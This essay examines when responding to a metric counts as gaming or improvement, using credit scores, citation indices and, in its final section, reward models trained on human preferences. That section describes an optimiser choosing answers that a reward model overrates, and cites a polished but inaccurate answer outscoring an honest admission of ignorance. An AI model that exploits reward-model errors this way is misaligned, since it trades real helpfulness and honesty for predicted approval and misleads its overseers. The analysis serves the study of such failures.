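Once the second judge's verdict decides the prize, entrants have a reason to find out who she is and give her wine. Her verdict, like the first judge's, then depends on the state she is actually in, so it too can differ from the target. The organisers can call this gaming as long as their target is still the verdict she would give sober. If they define the best jam as whichever one she picks, the score and the target are identical again, and the causal test can no longer detect gaming.

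An entrant can also exploit the reference conditions. If the judge tastes one spoonful from each jar, an entrant may score higher by making a jam so sweet that one spoonful is delicious and a whole jar is sickening. If s₀ includes tasting only a spoonful, the extra sweetness is an improvement. The organisers could call it gaming only if they defined the target as the judge's verdict after eating the jam for a week, as a buyer would. Similarly, a person rating answers to questions may approve a false one if the reference conditions don't give her time to check it.

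None of this helps when a fixed formula produces the score. Neither a grade point average nor a lender's published rule depends on anyone's mood, so there is no s for an applicant to influence. She might bribe the clerk who enters the figures, but that would be a breach of procedure. If she changes her own features honestly and within the rules, whether that counts as gaming depends on what the lender wanted the rule for.

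## Is creditworthiness more than passing the lender's rule?

Lenders usually want a scoring rule because they want their money back. Repayment therefore seems to give credit a standard outside the rule, since a borrower either pays or doesn't. But people use "creditworthy" to mean at least three things. If Carla applies for a mortgage, calling her creditworthy may mean that she would repay it, that she has a high credit score, or that she meets the current rules of the lender or of the company that will buy the loan. Her score is an index and her eligibility is a conferred status, but neither constitutes repayment.

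Papers on strategic classification often don't choose among these. The abstract of *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* contrasts actions that raise "perceived credit-worthiness" with actions that also raise "true credit-worthiness", but doesn't define the latter. It also mentions good and bad loans, which suggests that true credit-worthiness is about repayment. That would give the causal test an independent target, but we would still need to know which debt the borrower has to repay, and by when.

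### What a credit score predicts

FICO produces the credit scores that American lenders use most. FICO (2026) tells consumers that the scores predict how likely they are to pay back a credit obligation "as agreed". Its analysts need a more definite outcome to build a model. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* explains that they take two snapshots of each person's credit file, 24 months apart. They calculate the predictive variables from the earlier snapshot and use the later one to classify the person as a good or bad payer. Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, says its FICO score indicates how likely a consumer is to become more than 90 days delinquent in the next 24 months. The three bureaus own a rival score, VantageScore. According to VantageScore's *Lender FAQs*, its developers looked at whether borrowers defaulted within 24 months, and its tool for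 lenders counts a delinquency of 90 days or more as default.

A mortgage lender wants to know something slightly different. Carla could fall behind on her mortgage in its fifth year, or she could fall behind on a credit card while paying the mortgage on time. In its autumn report on American credit, FICO (2026) looks at people who had both a bank card and a student loan. Between 2024 and 2026, 14.0% of them fell at least 90 days behind on the card and 21.3% on the student loan. So the default rate depends on the type of debt, even for the same people over the same period.

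A score can also be wrong about repayment. The Federal Reserve told Congress that even the best-rated loans might default and the worst-rated might be repaid. A score can change even when the borrower has done nothing. In January 2023, VantageScore stopped counting medical debts that had gone to a collection agency. If Carla had an unpaid hospital bill in collections, her VantageScore could have risen without any change in her ability to repay a mortgage.

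### Renting a stranger's history

American credit card holders can name an authorised user, who may use the card but doesn't owe the debt. Since 1975, federal rules have required card companies that report to the credit bureaus to include the account in the authorised user's record if the user is married to the cardholder. Lenders must consider the account when they assess the spouse's credit. Regulators wrote the rules in response to complaints from women who couldn't get credit because joint accounts were on file only under their husbands' names. Card companies generally report all authorised users, without identifying which ones are spouses. A new user's file then shows the account's whole history, including the time before the user was added.

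In 2007, companies began to sell places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice known as piggybacking. The buyer pays a fee, and the cardholder gets part of it. The buyer receives neither a card nor the account number, so she can't spend anything, but her credit file may show twenty years of prompt payment.

In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) estimated how much this could raise a score. They worked at the Federal Reserve, whose staff had assembled about 300,000 credit records from June 2003 and built a scoring model that imitated the industry's methods. The model's scores are percentiles, so a person with a score of 25 is a quarter of the way up the distribution. The researchers added an imaginary authorised-user account to each of the 232,467 records that the model could score, then recalculated the score. The account dated from March 1987 and had a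 $15,000 limit, a balance of $1 and no late payments.

Scores rose by 6.9 points on average, but people with little credit history gained far more. Those whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from an average of 37.9, and those with no more than two accounts of their own gained 19.4, from an average of 44.6. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest category, moved up to near-prime, but only 7.9% of those with two or more recent delinquencies did. A long clean record therefore helps most when the file contains little else.

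Avery and colleagues chose an unusually good account to find a reasonable upper limit on the gain in score. The authorised-user accounts that people actually had raised their scores by only 0.49 points on average. The researchers couldn't determine how many people buy places on accounts, because credit records don't show it.

If the target is repayment, buying a place on someone else's card looks like gaming. Avery and colleagues say that piggybacking may improve access to credit without improving "true creditworthiness". They didn't track whether buyers repaid, but it is hard to see how a card that Carla can't use would help her pay a mortgage, except indirectly, because the higher score may get her a lower interest rate. If that reduced her risk of default from 20% to 19%, the causal definition would count the purchase as an improvement. Her score would still overstate her prospects if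 it now suggested a risk of 10%.

### Why FICO didn't just ignore these accounts

A genuine authorised-user account can help a lender predict how its user will repay. A wife who uses her husband's card, for example, may share his income or his way of managing money. Avery and colleagues tested this by rebuilding their model without authorised-user accounts. They compared how well the two versions separated good payers from bad ones on new accounts for which people were liable themselves. The original scored 57.1 and the rebuilt model 57.0 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure on which higher is better. The difference was small overall but generally larger for people with few accounts or short histories, who also gain most from buying a place on someone else's account.

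A toy calculation shows how buyers make authorised-user accounts less reliable as evidence. Suppose 10% of new borrowers with a genuine authorised-user account default, and 20% of those without one. If a lender has 100 genuine users and 100 people from the second group buy a place on an account, it sees 200 files with the same kind of account. Ten of the genuine users and twenty of the buyers default, so the rate is 15%. A lender who expected 10% loses money at first. Once it adjusts its formula, the genuine users pay for the risk the buyers added.

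FICO first responded by planning to ignore authorised users' accounts in the next version of its score, FICO 08, as Inman (2007) reported in June 2007. According to *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap* (2007), FICO wanted to protect lenders from services that sold credit histories so that applicants could misrepresent their own. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reports that several banks then told FICO they relied on its score to meet their legal duty to consider a spouse's credit. The change would also have affected many people who had not bought a credit history, since FICO estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users.

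FICO changed course in 2008, when its *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts* announced a technique to reduce the effect of "intentional tampering" while letting spouses and other genuine users benefit. The announcement did not explain how the technique works. Since the records generally don't show who is married to whom, the formula presumably has to use other information to identify genuine accounts. Sellers would then have a reason to find out what that information is and imitate it.

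Piggybacking may also have worked less well than its sellers claimed. *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* (Duque-Ribeiro) describes a case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought against RCA Credit Services. RCA had told customers that piggybacking would always lift their FICO scores into the 700s. FICO's simulations showed that it rarely did so quickly for people with low scores, which fits the Federal Reserve's finding about borrowers with recent delinquencies. RCA lost the case. At trial, the FTC argued that RCA had deceived its customers about what piggybacking could do, not that the customers had deceived lenders.

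If the target is the score itself, buying a place as an authorised user on an old account is an improvement under any formula that counts the account. VantageScore doesn't count authorised-user accounts, so the same purchase could raise one of Carla's credit scores and leave another unchanged.

### When not paying counts as paying

The CARES Act, the American pandemic relief law of March 2020, changed what went into credit records. A lender could agree to let a borrower postpone payments, an arrangement called forbearance. If the account was up to date before the agreement and the borrower kept to its terms, the lender had to keep reporting the account as current.

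Suppose Carla and Dora each owe $1,500 a month on a mortgage, and both lose their jobs. Carla's lender agrees to a six-month pause, and Dora's refuses. Neither pays anything for six months, and then both start paying again, so the two lenders have received the same amount of money. Dora has fallen more than 90 days behind, so the developers of a credit score would class her as a bad payer. Carla's file shows her account as up to date because she has missed no payment that was due.

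This shows that repayment has two meanings. If it means paying "as agreed", a lender can change what counts as default by changing the terms. If it means that the lender gets its money back, a new agreement can affect repayment only by changing what the borrower pays. Carla has repaid so far in the first sense and Dora hasn't, but in the second sense they have repaid equally.

The effect of the reporting rule on scores is hard to isolate. According to FICO, the average score rose from 708 in April 2020 to 716 in April 2021, and peaked at 718 in April 2023. But many households also received government payments and spent less during the pandemic, so the first-year rise of eight points doesn't measure the rule's effect.

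Student loans show more clearly how the records changed. FICO ranks five kinds of debt by how reliably people pay them. Student loans came last in 2015–2017, second in 2020–2022, and last again in 2024–2026. FICO calls this ranking a payment hierarchy, but few borrowers can have chosen to put student loans second, because the government had paused payments on most federal student loans for much of that time. Payments resumed in autumn 2023, but for another year, known as the on-ramp, loan servicers didn't report missed payments to the bureaus.

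During the on-ramp, unlike the pause, payments were due. A borrower who missed them hadn't paid as agreed, but her score didn't show it. FICO says in an earlier edition of its report that the average score had fallen by two points since 2024, to 715, partly because reporting of student-loan delinquencies had resumed. By April 2026 the average was 714. But about 3.2 million people with a payment due had a recent student-loan delinquency, and their scores had fallen by 38 points on average over the year. People who had been paying without any delinquency gained six points.

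A borrower's score can drop 38 points without her becoming less reliable. Someone who missed every payment from early 2024 to early 2025 behaved the same way throughout, but only the later missed payments reached her file. Still, the new reports seem to contain useful information, since FICO found that people with a recent student-loan delinquency were also more often behind on their cards, personal loans, car loans and mortgages.

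### Eligible on Sunday but not on Saturday

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders. A lender can submit an application to its Desktop Underwriter software to find out whether the loan would qualify for purchase. Until November 2025, a sole borrower needed a credit score of at least 620. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced that it would remove this minimum for files created on or after 16 November, and its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) confirmed the change.

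Suppose Carla's score was 610. She was ineligible if her lender created the file on Saturday 15 November, but the minimum score no longer applied to her if the lender waited until Sunday, even though her chance of repaying was the same on both days.

On Sunday, Fannie Mae replaced the minimum credit score with a standard based on its software's own assessment of credit risk, which she could still fail. Bill Pulte, who heads the agency that regulates Fannie Mae, called the change a "big deal for consumers" but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", according to Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. If he is right about underwriting, the change may have altered few people's status.

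The same update removed a minimum credit score of 720 for some borrowers who already had several mortgages and were financing a second home or investment property. The change also applied to resubmitted files, so an application that had failed a week earlier could now pass if nothing else was wrong with it.

While the 620 minimum was in force, the credit score was part of the definition of eligibility. If Carla had bought a place on an old account and raised her score from 610 to 625, she would have met that condition, whether or not she became more likely to repay. Under the new standard, buying a place helps her only if the software's assessment counts that kind of account in her favor.

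### Four events and three targets

The table below shows, for each target, whether an event is gaming or improvement when the credit score is the rule that people respond to.

| Event | Target: repaying the mortgage | Target: having a given score | Target: being eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla pays down her card debt | Improvement if it leaves her better able to pay | Improvement | Improvement if it takes her over a threshold |
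| Carla buys a place on a stranger's card | Gaming, unless a cheaper loan makes her less likely to default | Improvement if the formula counts the account | Improvement if it takes her over a threshold |
| Her lender reports a paused loan as current | Neither; the report doesn't change what she pays | Neither; the score stays higher than if the lender had reported her late | Neither; she may stay eligible as a result |
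| Fannie Mae removes its minimum score | Neither; her chance of repaying is the same | Neither; her score is the same | Neither; she may become eligible without acting |

Paying down debt doesn't always improve Carla's ability to repay. Suppose she borrows $3,000 from her brother to clear her card before applying for a mortgage, and promises to pay him back once she has it. The credit bureaus don't know about her brother's loan, so her score rises. She still owes as much as before, so if repayment is the target, she has gamed the score.

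The verdicts on eligibility also depend on where the threshold is. If the minimum is 620, a purchase that raises Carla's score from 560 to 600 doesn't change her eligibility. Under the causal definition the purchase is gaming, although most people would call it a waste of money.

The rows for forbearance reporting and the removal of the minimum have no verdict because the causal definitions cover only people's responses to a rule. In these cases, the lender changed the record and Fannie Mae changed the standard. A politician could still announce that more Americans had become creditworthy. That might be true if "creditworthy" means eligible for a loan, but it wouldn't show that more of them would repay.

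### How far repayment can check a score

Lenders can use repayment data to compare credit scores without relying on any one of them. In a white paper, FICO compared an older score with a newer one, FICO Score 10T, on mortgages from 2016 and 2017. Of the borrowers who fell at least 90 days behind within 24 months, 43% had been in the lowest tenth under the older score and 51% under the newer one. FICO sells both scores and published the comparison to argue against VantageScore, so its figures need independent confirmation. But VantageScore could respond with its own repayment data, and neither company can show that its score is better just by showing that the score follows its own formula.

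The check works much better for groups than for individuals. If a lender gives Carla a 5% chance of default and she defaults, the lender may still have been right about her risk. If 300 out of 1,000 borrowers with the same 5% estimate default, the estimate was almost certainly too low.

Lenders also see only the repayments of people who got loans. As FICO points out, the 620 minimum left almost no loans below that score in Fannie Mae's published data. We can't tell from those data how well a score would have separated good payers from bad ones among the people the minimum excluded. FICO complains that this makes its older score look weaker than it is, because lenders used that score to exclude people.

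The same gap arises when developers build a score. FICO examined people whose files contained debts in collection or adverse public records but no earlier credit account. Over the next 24 months, only 18.8% built enough repayment history for FICO to classify them. Those few had probably shown a lender substantial income or assets, or accepted a tightly controlled product such as a secured card, so they are a poor guide to the other 81.2%. If every lender refuses an applicant, "would repay" describes what she would have done with a loan she never got. Fannie Mae may now collect some of the missing evidence by buying loans to people with scores under 620, though only if its software accepts their applications.

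Some people in the business have little reason to care about this evidence. A lender that sells Carla's mortgage soon after making it passes on most of the risk that she will default. If the lender pays its loan officer for each completed sale, he needs her to be eligible. He can see her place on a stranger's card as an improvement, but it is gaming to Fannie Mae, which will lose money if she stops paying. Fannie Mae requires lenders to submit data that are true, correct and complete, but the rented account might meet even this requirement, because the card and its history are real.

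Another of Fannie Mae's changes in November 2025 shows how a loan's eligibility may not reflect the facts about the borrower. Suppose Carla takes out a $20,000 car loan just before closing and tells nobody, but a later credit check reveals it. For certain loans, a lender that has met all the conditions no longer has to reassess the application to confirm that Fannie Mae could buy the loan. If the rule concerns what Carla really owed, the software may have been wrong to pass her, though the result stands, just as a run stands when a scorer records it by mistake. If it concerns only the debts in her file, the software made no mistake, and Fannie Mae won't learn that the car loan mattered unless she falls behind.

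## Is citation impact more than a count of citations?

A university that wants to hire researchers with high impact often counts citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. It does so because it has no event to wait for that would settle who had impact, as a lender does when waiting to see who repays. Whether anyone can game citation impact depends on whether impact is the count itself or something the count is evidence for.

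### Two ways of counting

Journals compete on the impact factor. Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher developed it to help choose journals for a new citation index, according to Clarivate (2026), which now publishes it every June. To calculate a journal's impact factor for 2025, Clarivate counts the citations that papers from 2025 make to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024. It then divides that count by the number of articles and similar items the journal published in those years.

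Suppose a journal published a total of 100 articles in 2023 and 2024, and papers from 2025 cite them 200 times. Its 2025 impact factor is 2.0. If the editor persuades ten authors to add two references each to those articles, it rises to 2.2. She has to specify the years, because references to the journal's 2022 articles wouldn't count.

The usual measure for individual researchers is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. It is the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Suppose Elena has seven papers, with 30, 12, 8, 5, 4, 4 and 1 citations. Her h-index is 4, because only four papers have five or more. One more citation to a paper that has four would raise it to 5. Four more would raise it to 6 if they brought her next three papers up to six citations each. Her total would grow only from 64 to 69. If all five citations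 had gone to her most cited paper, her h-index would still be 4.

Ioannidis and Maniadis, in *Quantitative Research Assessment*, say that the h-index is easier to game than total citations, and suggest dividing the total by the square of the h-index as a check. The average ratio is about 4. Elena's falls from 4 to 1.9 after the extra citations, which would suggest that somebody had aimed them at raising her h-index.

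Both measures are indices, like a grade point average. But universities also use the impact factor to judge new articles that nobody has had time to cite, and then it works as a prediction, which can be wrong. In *Fraud by Numbers*, Biagioli gives the example of an article in *Nature* that receives a handful of citations in two years, when the journal's impact factor suggested about 43. An author who gets a weak paper into *Nature* by faking the peer reviews may therefore game the prediction, even if the university cares only about citations. The paper would probably gain some citations from appearing there, though. Ioannidis and Maniadis note that when several journals publish the same article, the versions in journals with higher impact factors get more citations.

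### Books that nobody can cook enough

Mario Biagioli, who teaches law and communication at UCLA, doubts that citation numbers measure anything beyond themselves. He argues that "excellence" refers to nothing anyone could define, because a university can be excellent at whatever it does. The word gets its meaning from figures such as test scores, alumni donations and citations. He calls "impact" "a number in search of meaning" and thinks it is just as hard to define.

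Biagioli describes many ways to raise a citation count. Researchers form rings and agree to cite one another. Peer reviewers ask for citations to their own work in return for a good report. One scientist invented three co-authors with posts at Caltech, and some companies sell places on the author lists of finished papers. Biagioli calls all this post-production misconduct because it leaves the paper's content alone. In *Watch out for cheats in citation game* (2016), he observes that the science in such papers is usually not in question. The US government defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and the members of a citation ring may have done none of these. Biagioli and Lippman, in *Metrics and the New Ecologies of Academic Misconduct*, therefore call these acts "bureaucratic crimes" more than "epistemic crimes".

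Biagioli also points out that people who inflate their citations have no definite figure to reach, unlike someone who fakes climate data to show that temperatures have fallen by 1.5 degrees. Citation impact is high or low only in comparison with other people's, so there is no way to know "when the books have been cooked enough". Cheats can only keep adding citations, which makes the misconduct inflationary.

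Impact could still be something real even if researchers always want to inflate their numbers further. An angler who exaggerates her catch may always wish she had added another pound, but the fish still has a weight. The inflation comes from competition for rank. The average rank is fixed, so when one researcher moves up, others move down and have a reason to inflate their own numbers.

Sometimes a cheat can also stop at a certain point. In 2016 Biagioli himself wrote that many academic fraudsters want a CV that matches their university's targets, so they "aim high, but not too high". Italy, for example, set thresholds for promotion at the median for professors who already held the rank. A candidate could stop arranging citations once he had passed the median. But if enough people get promoted this way, the median rises the next time officials calculate it, and later candidates need more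 citations than he did.

### What makes a citation fake

If inflating one's impact falsifies no claim, it isn't obvious why Biagioli should call it misconduct. Biagioli and Lippman wonder whether that is the right term, but their writings contain several reasons for keeping it.

Some manipulations break a law or rule that has nothing to do with the meaning of "impact", such as hacking a journal's database to add one's name to somebody else's paper. Others are unfair to competitors. Biagioli and Lippman say that an artificially enhanced CV gives its owner an advantage over people who play fair, and that this seems to meet the legal definition of fraud. If a hiring committee counts citations, an honest applicant loses out to one who inflated their count, whether or not the count measures anything. But fairness can't be the whole answer. An applicant who earns more citations by working every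 weekend also has an advantage, so we still need to know which citations are dishonest.

Biagioli comes closest to an answer when he says that impact is relational. A citation connects two papers, and people who manipulate metrics fake the connection, which he compares to falsifying a family tree. Nobody can falsify a family tree unless some people really are related and others aren't, and similarly a citation can be fake only if there are genuine ones. An author who cites a paper normally implies that it bears on her own. If she cites it unread because somebody paid her, she misleads her readers. So a bought citation does falsify something, though not a scientific result, and "bureaucratic" seems too mild a word for it. The word fits better when a university pays a productive outsider for short visits so that it can list his publications as its own.

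Biagioli could accept all this and still deny that impact is a real quality. Guerra (2024), in *Citation metrics and strategic mutations of scientific research*, compares traded citations to counterfeit money. A banknote has value only because people accept it, yet a forged note differs from a genuine one because of who printed it. A citation can likewise be counterfeit because of how it came about, even if a count of genuine citations measures no quality beyond the count itself.

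### Does the count track influence?

Many scientists think that citation counts measure how much a piece of work influenced later research. Ioannidis and Maniadis say that impact is what should matter about a scientist's papers, and that citation metrics are surrogates for it. The sociologist Robert Merton held that scientists cite to acknowledge intellectual debts. His constructivist critics replied that scientific knowledge is partly a product of politics, money and rhetoric, so a citation needn't reflect the content of the cited paper. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, quote a review of the evidence that found both kinds of motive but concluded that people's reasons for citing are not so random that citations lose their value as a measure.

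The working test for constituted outcomes also suggests that influence is separate from the count. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the citation counts of a few ordinary researchers in two databases. In their best year, these researchers had on average 43% fewer citations in Scopus, which selects the journals it covers, than in Google Scholar, which indexes almost anything it finds online. Their work was equally influential whichever database was used to count its citations.

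Nobody can observe influence directly, so Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared the h-index with scientific awards, such as prizes and membership of national academies. They ranked the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) by h-index and by awards. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both rankings put every pair of people in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and 0 if the two cases are equally common. For physicists in Scopus, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 but had fallen to 0.00 by 2019.

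Longer author lists seem to be part of the reason. Among these physicists, the average number of co-authors per paper rose from 78 in 1994 to 952 in 2019, because large consortia list every member on every paper. Each member's h-index counts those papers' citations in full. Koltun and Hafner also tested a version called h-frac, which first divides each paper's citations by its number of authors, so a paper with 2,000 citations and 1,000 authors counts as having two. Across all four fields and both databases, τ in 2019 averaged 0.32 for h-frac and 0.16 for the ordinary h-index. The τ for the h-index still declined when they left out everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors.

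These results are a problem for the view that impact simply is the h-index. On that view, a falling correlation with awards would be no reason to reconsider the index, but Koltun and Hafner think it is. The results don't show that physicists were gaming the h-index, since members of a consortium may just be following its custom.

Awards are an imperfect check because they reflect reputation, which can differ from influence, and because prize committees may look at citations themselves. The study also covers only people who were already highly cited, and the h-index probably distinguishes them from everyone else better than it distinguishes them from one another.

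### Citing oneself for promotion

Under a 2010 law, Italian academics who want to become associate or full professors must first obtain national accreditation. In the sciences, the rules that followed used three indicators: the number of articles, the number of citations and the h-index. Candidates generally had to pass the threshold on two of them, and self-citations counted.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effects in national data. They defined a country's "inwardness" as the percentage of its citations that come from papers with at least one author in that country. This includes citations traded within rings of Italian colleagues, which individual self-citation figures leave out. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% for papers published in 2000 to 30.7% for those published in 2016. The rise of 10.1 percentage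 points was nearly twice the average of 5.2 for the eleven rich countries they compared. Most of it came after 2008, and in that period Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields.

The trend changed around 2010, slightly before the new rules. Baccini and colleagues explain the early change by noting that a citation made in 2013 to a paper from 2010 counts towards the figure for 2010. International collaboration can also raise inwardness, but Italy's level of collaboration stayed low. They conclude that strategic citation is the most likely explanation, although they didn't observe anyone arranging a citation.

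Abramo and colleagues object that this measure counts too much. If an American paper cites one by an Italian and an American, the citation counts as an Italian self-citation. Inwardness can also rise just because foreigners cite Italian work less, and the data include humanities scholars and company researchers who faced no citation thresholds. They instead followed 15,037 Italian professors and counted only the professors' citations to their own papers. These rose from 1.74 per publication in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. After they allowed for other influences, such as how many earlier papers a professor had available to cite, the self-citation rate had risen by 9.5%. The rise depended on how much a professor stood to gain.

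Each study partly makes up for a weakness in the other. Abramo and colleagues did not compare their professors with foreign ones, so a worldwide trend might explain some of the 9.5% they report, but Baccini and colleagues found that Italy diverged from similar countries. Together, the two studies make it likely that the thresholds changed how Italian scientists cite.

It is harder to tell how much of the change was gaming. Abramo and colleagues point out that professors who know that citations count may simply take more care to credit their own earlier work. Suppose a professor's new paper builds on six of her old ones. Before the reform she would have cited four of them. Now she cites all six, plus three old papers that the new one doesn't build on. Two of the five extra citations correct an omission and three are padding, but a database would record all five as self-citations without distinguishing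 between them.

### Fifty citations for sale

To find out whether a researcher can buy citations, Ibrahim and colleagues invented an author at a nonexistent university and used ChatGPT to write 20 papers on fake news under the author's name. The papers cited only this author's work. After the team posted them on preprint servers, which host papers that haven't been peer reviewed, Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. Twenty papers that each cite the other 19 would give exactly those figures, although some of the references were to papers nobody had written.

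They then contacted a company that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster" and bought 50 citations. The citations came from five papers, four of which appeared one after another in the same special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry. Two of the five papers never mentioned any of their listed references in the text.

Most academics who answered a survey at ten leading universities said they consider citations when evaluating candidates, and over 60% of those relied mainly on Google Scholar. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so the percentages may not be representative. Even so, someone who buys citations could still benefit if just one committee looks at their profile.

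Suppose one of Elena's papers has four citations, and she pays someone who never reads it to cite it once. If the target is the count, she has improved, because her total citations rise from 64 to 65 and her h-index from 4 to 5, just as they would if a grateful colleague had cited the paper.

If the target is influence on other researchers, Elena has gamed the count, because nobody has used her work. But the bought citation could lead somebody to it. Abramo and colleagues cite an estimate that each additional self-citation leads to roughly one more citation from other people after a year, and roughly three after five years. If a bought citation works the same way, and one reader finds Elena's paper, builds on it and cites it, her influence has grown and the causal definition counts the purchase as an improvement. Her total would still overstate her influence, because the bought citation reflects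 no use of her work.

If the target is the paper's quality, the purchase is gaming again, but so is anything else Elena now does to raise her score, because the paper is finished and she can't make it better. By the simple causal definition, even a conference talk is gaming if it leads ten people to use and cite the paper. It is hard to defend the talk by saying that it only brought an overlooked paper the citations it deserved, because nobody knows how many citations a paper of a given quality deserves. Authors also sometimes cite a bad paper to refute it. Citations are therefore better evidence of influence than of quality.

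### Why Clarivate withholds some impact factors

Clarivate defines the impact factor, but every year it refuses to publish some results that follow from its own formula. In 2025 it withheld the impact factors of 20 journals, four for citation stacking, in which journals trade citations, and the others for excessive self-citation (Retraction Watch, 2025). It withheld 17 in 2024, four in 2023 and 33 in 2020. These totals are a poor measure of manipulation because the number of journals Clarivate covers also changes. Retraction Watch (2024) attributes part of the increase in 2024 to the 7,200 journals that Clarivate had added to its reports.

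Clarivate can suppress a journal even when it has counted the citations correctly. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), it does so when self-citation or stacking distorts the impact factor so much that it doesn't fairly reflect the journal's "citation performance in the literature". Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) explains that, for self-citation, the company ranks all the journals in a category with and without their self-citations and measures how far each one moves. Suppose 80 of a journal's 200 citations are self-citations, and its impact factor is 2.0 with them and 1.2 without. If excluding self-citations would drop it from 20th to 60th out of 100 journals, much of its standing comes from citing itself.

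Even if these exclusions are just part of a longer formula for counting citations, Clarivate needed a reason to choose which pattern to exclude, and it couldn't get one from the citation records alone. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that we can't be certain somebody bought a citation just by looking at who cites whom. To flag suspicious cases, they propose an index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a researcher at least n times. One author they investigated scored 45. They also warn that a high score doesn't prove misconduct, since a pioneer may deserve dozens of citations in a single paper. Two researchers could therefore have identical records, one through honest citations and the other through bought ones. If the honest researcher has had more impact, then no formula based only on those records can define impact.

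Clarivate appears to base these suppressions on whether people cited a journal's articles because they found them useful. It has to infer this from citation patterns, so it can make mistakes. For example, a journal that publishes most of the work in a small field may cite itself heavily for good reasons.

Other decisions suggest a different standard, one that includes the quality of the work. In 2025 Clarivate left citations to retracted papers out of the impact factor for the first time. A representative told Retraction Watch that this affected 1% of journals, none of which lost their impact factor. A citation to a retracted paper can still record real influence, because a scientist may have relied on the paper before its retraction. Clarivate had little reason to exclude such citations unless it also wanted the impact factor to reflect whether the work is sound. Clarivate has also acted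 on quality more directly. According to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*, it stopped indexing new articles from the journal *Cureus* because of concerns about their quality, and later removed the journal from its database, so *Cureus* lost its impact factor.

In Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026), a company executive calls the reports that contain the impact factor a "gold-standard benchmark". Google Scholar, by contrast, kept counting the invented author's citations even after one of the preprint servers deleted the citing papers.

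## Can a model game a reward model trained only to predict approval?

A citation count adds up what other researchers have already done, while the scores developers use to train chatbots predict what people would choose if asked. Developers have no formula for helpfulness, and they can't pay people to judge every answer a model produces in training. So people judge a sample, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict how they would judge the rest.

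### From choices to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models that summarise Reddit posts. People chose the better of two summaries of a post. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, then trained the summarising model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

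The usual formula for fitting a reward model comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of one point makes it 0.73, and a lead of two points makes it 0.88. People supply only choices, not scores. The fitting procedure adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so the penalty is 0.11 for a choice assigned a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for one assigned 0.1.

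When Stiennon and colleagues trained the summarising model, they subtracted a second penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward = r − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

This has the same form as an applicant's score minus the cost of changing her features. If training makes a summary twice as probable, the penalty for that summary is 0.69β. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's summaries is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far training has moved a model from its starting point.

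### Whose idea of helpful?

Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that they themselves would judge good, and hired labellers to judge on their behalf. They trained the labellers and kept checking their choices. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A labeller in this project could choose wrongly by preferring a summary that the researchers would have rejected.

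Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave their raters more freedom in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. The researchers mostly let them "interpret these concepts as they see fit". That makes the target a response-dependent property, namely being the answer these crowdworkers choose. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, so other raters might well have produced a different target.

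Bai and colleagues didn't equate helpfulness with approval. They told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, and they tested their reward models on comparisons whose correct answers other people had already settled. In one comparison, a polished but inaccurate explanation of American elections scored far above an honest admission of ignorance. If a developer does hold that being helpful just means winning the raters' approval, no further fact about helpfulness could show the raters wrong, but the reward model could still mispredict what they approve of.

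### Two answers and two numbers

Let an answer's approval be the share of raters who would choose it over some fixed reference answer, and let its predicted approval be the reward model's estimate of that share. An optimiser has to choose between two answers:

| Answer | Approval | Predicted approval | Error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.85 | +0.45 |

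The optimiser chooses by predicted approval alone, so it picks B. Predicted approval is 0.17 higher than it would have been with A, but actual approval is 0.30 lower. This is gaming in the causal sense, even if helpfulness is nothing but approval. The model doesn't have to understand or intend anything, since the optimiser may just generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score.

Anyone can discover the mistake by showing B and the reference answer to 100 new raters. About 40 will choose B, although the reward model predicted 85.

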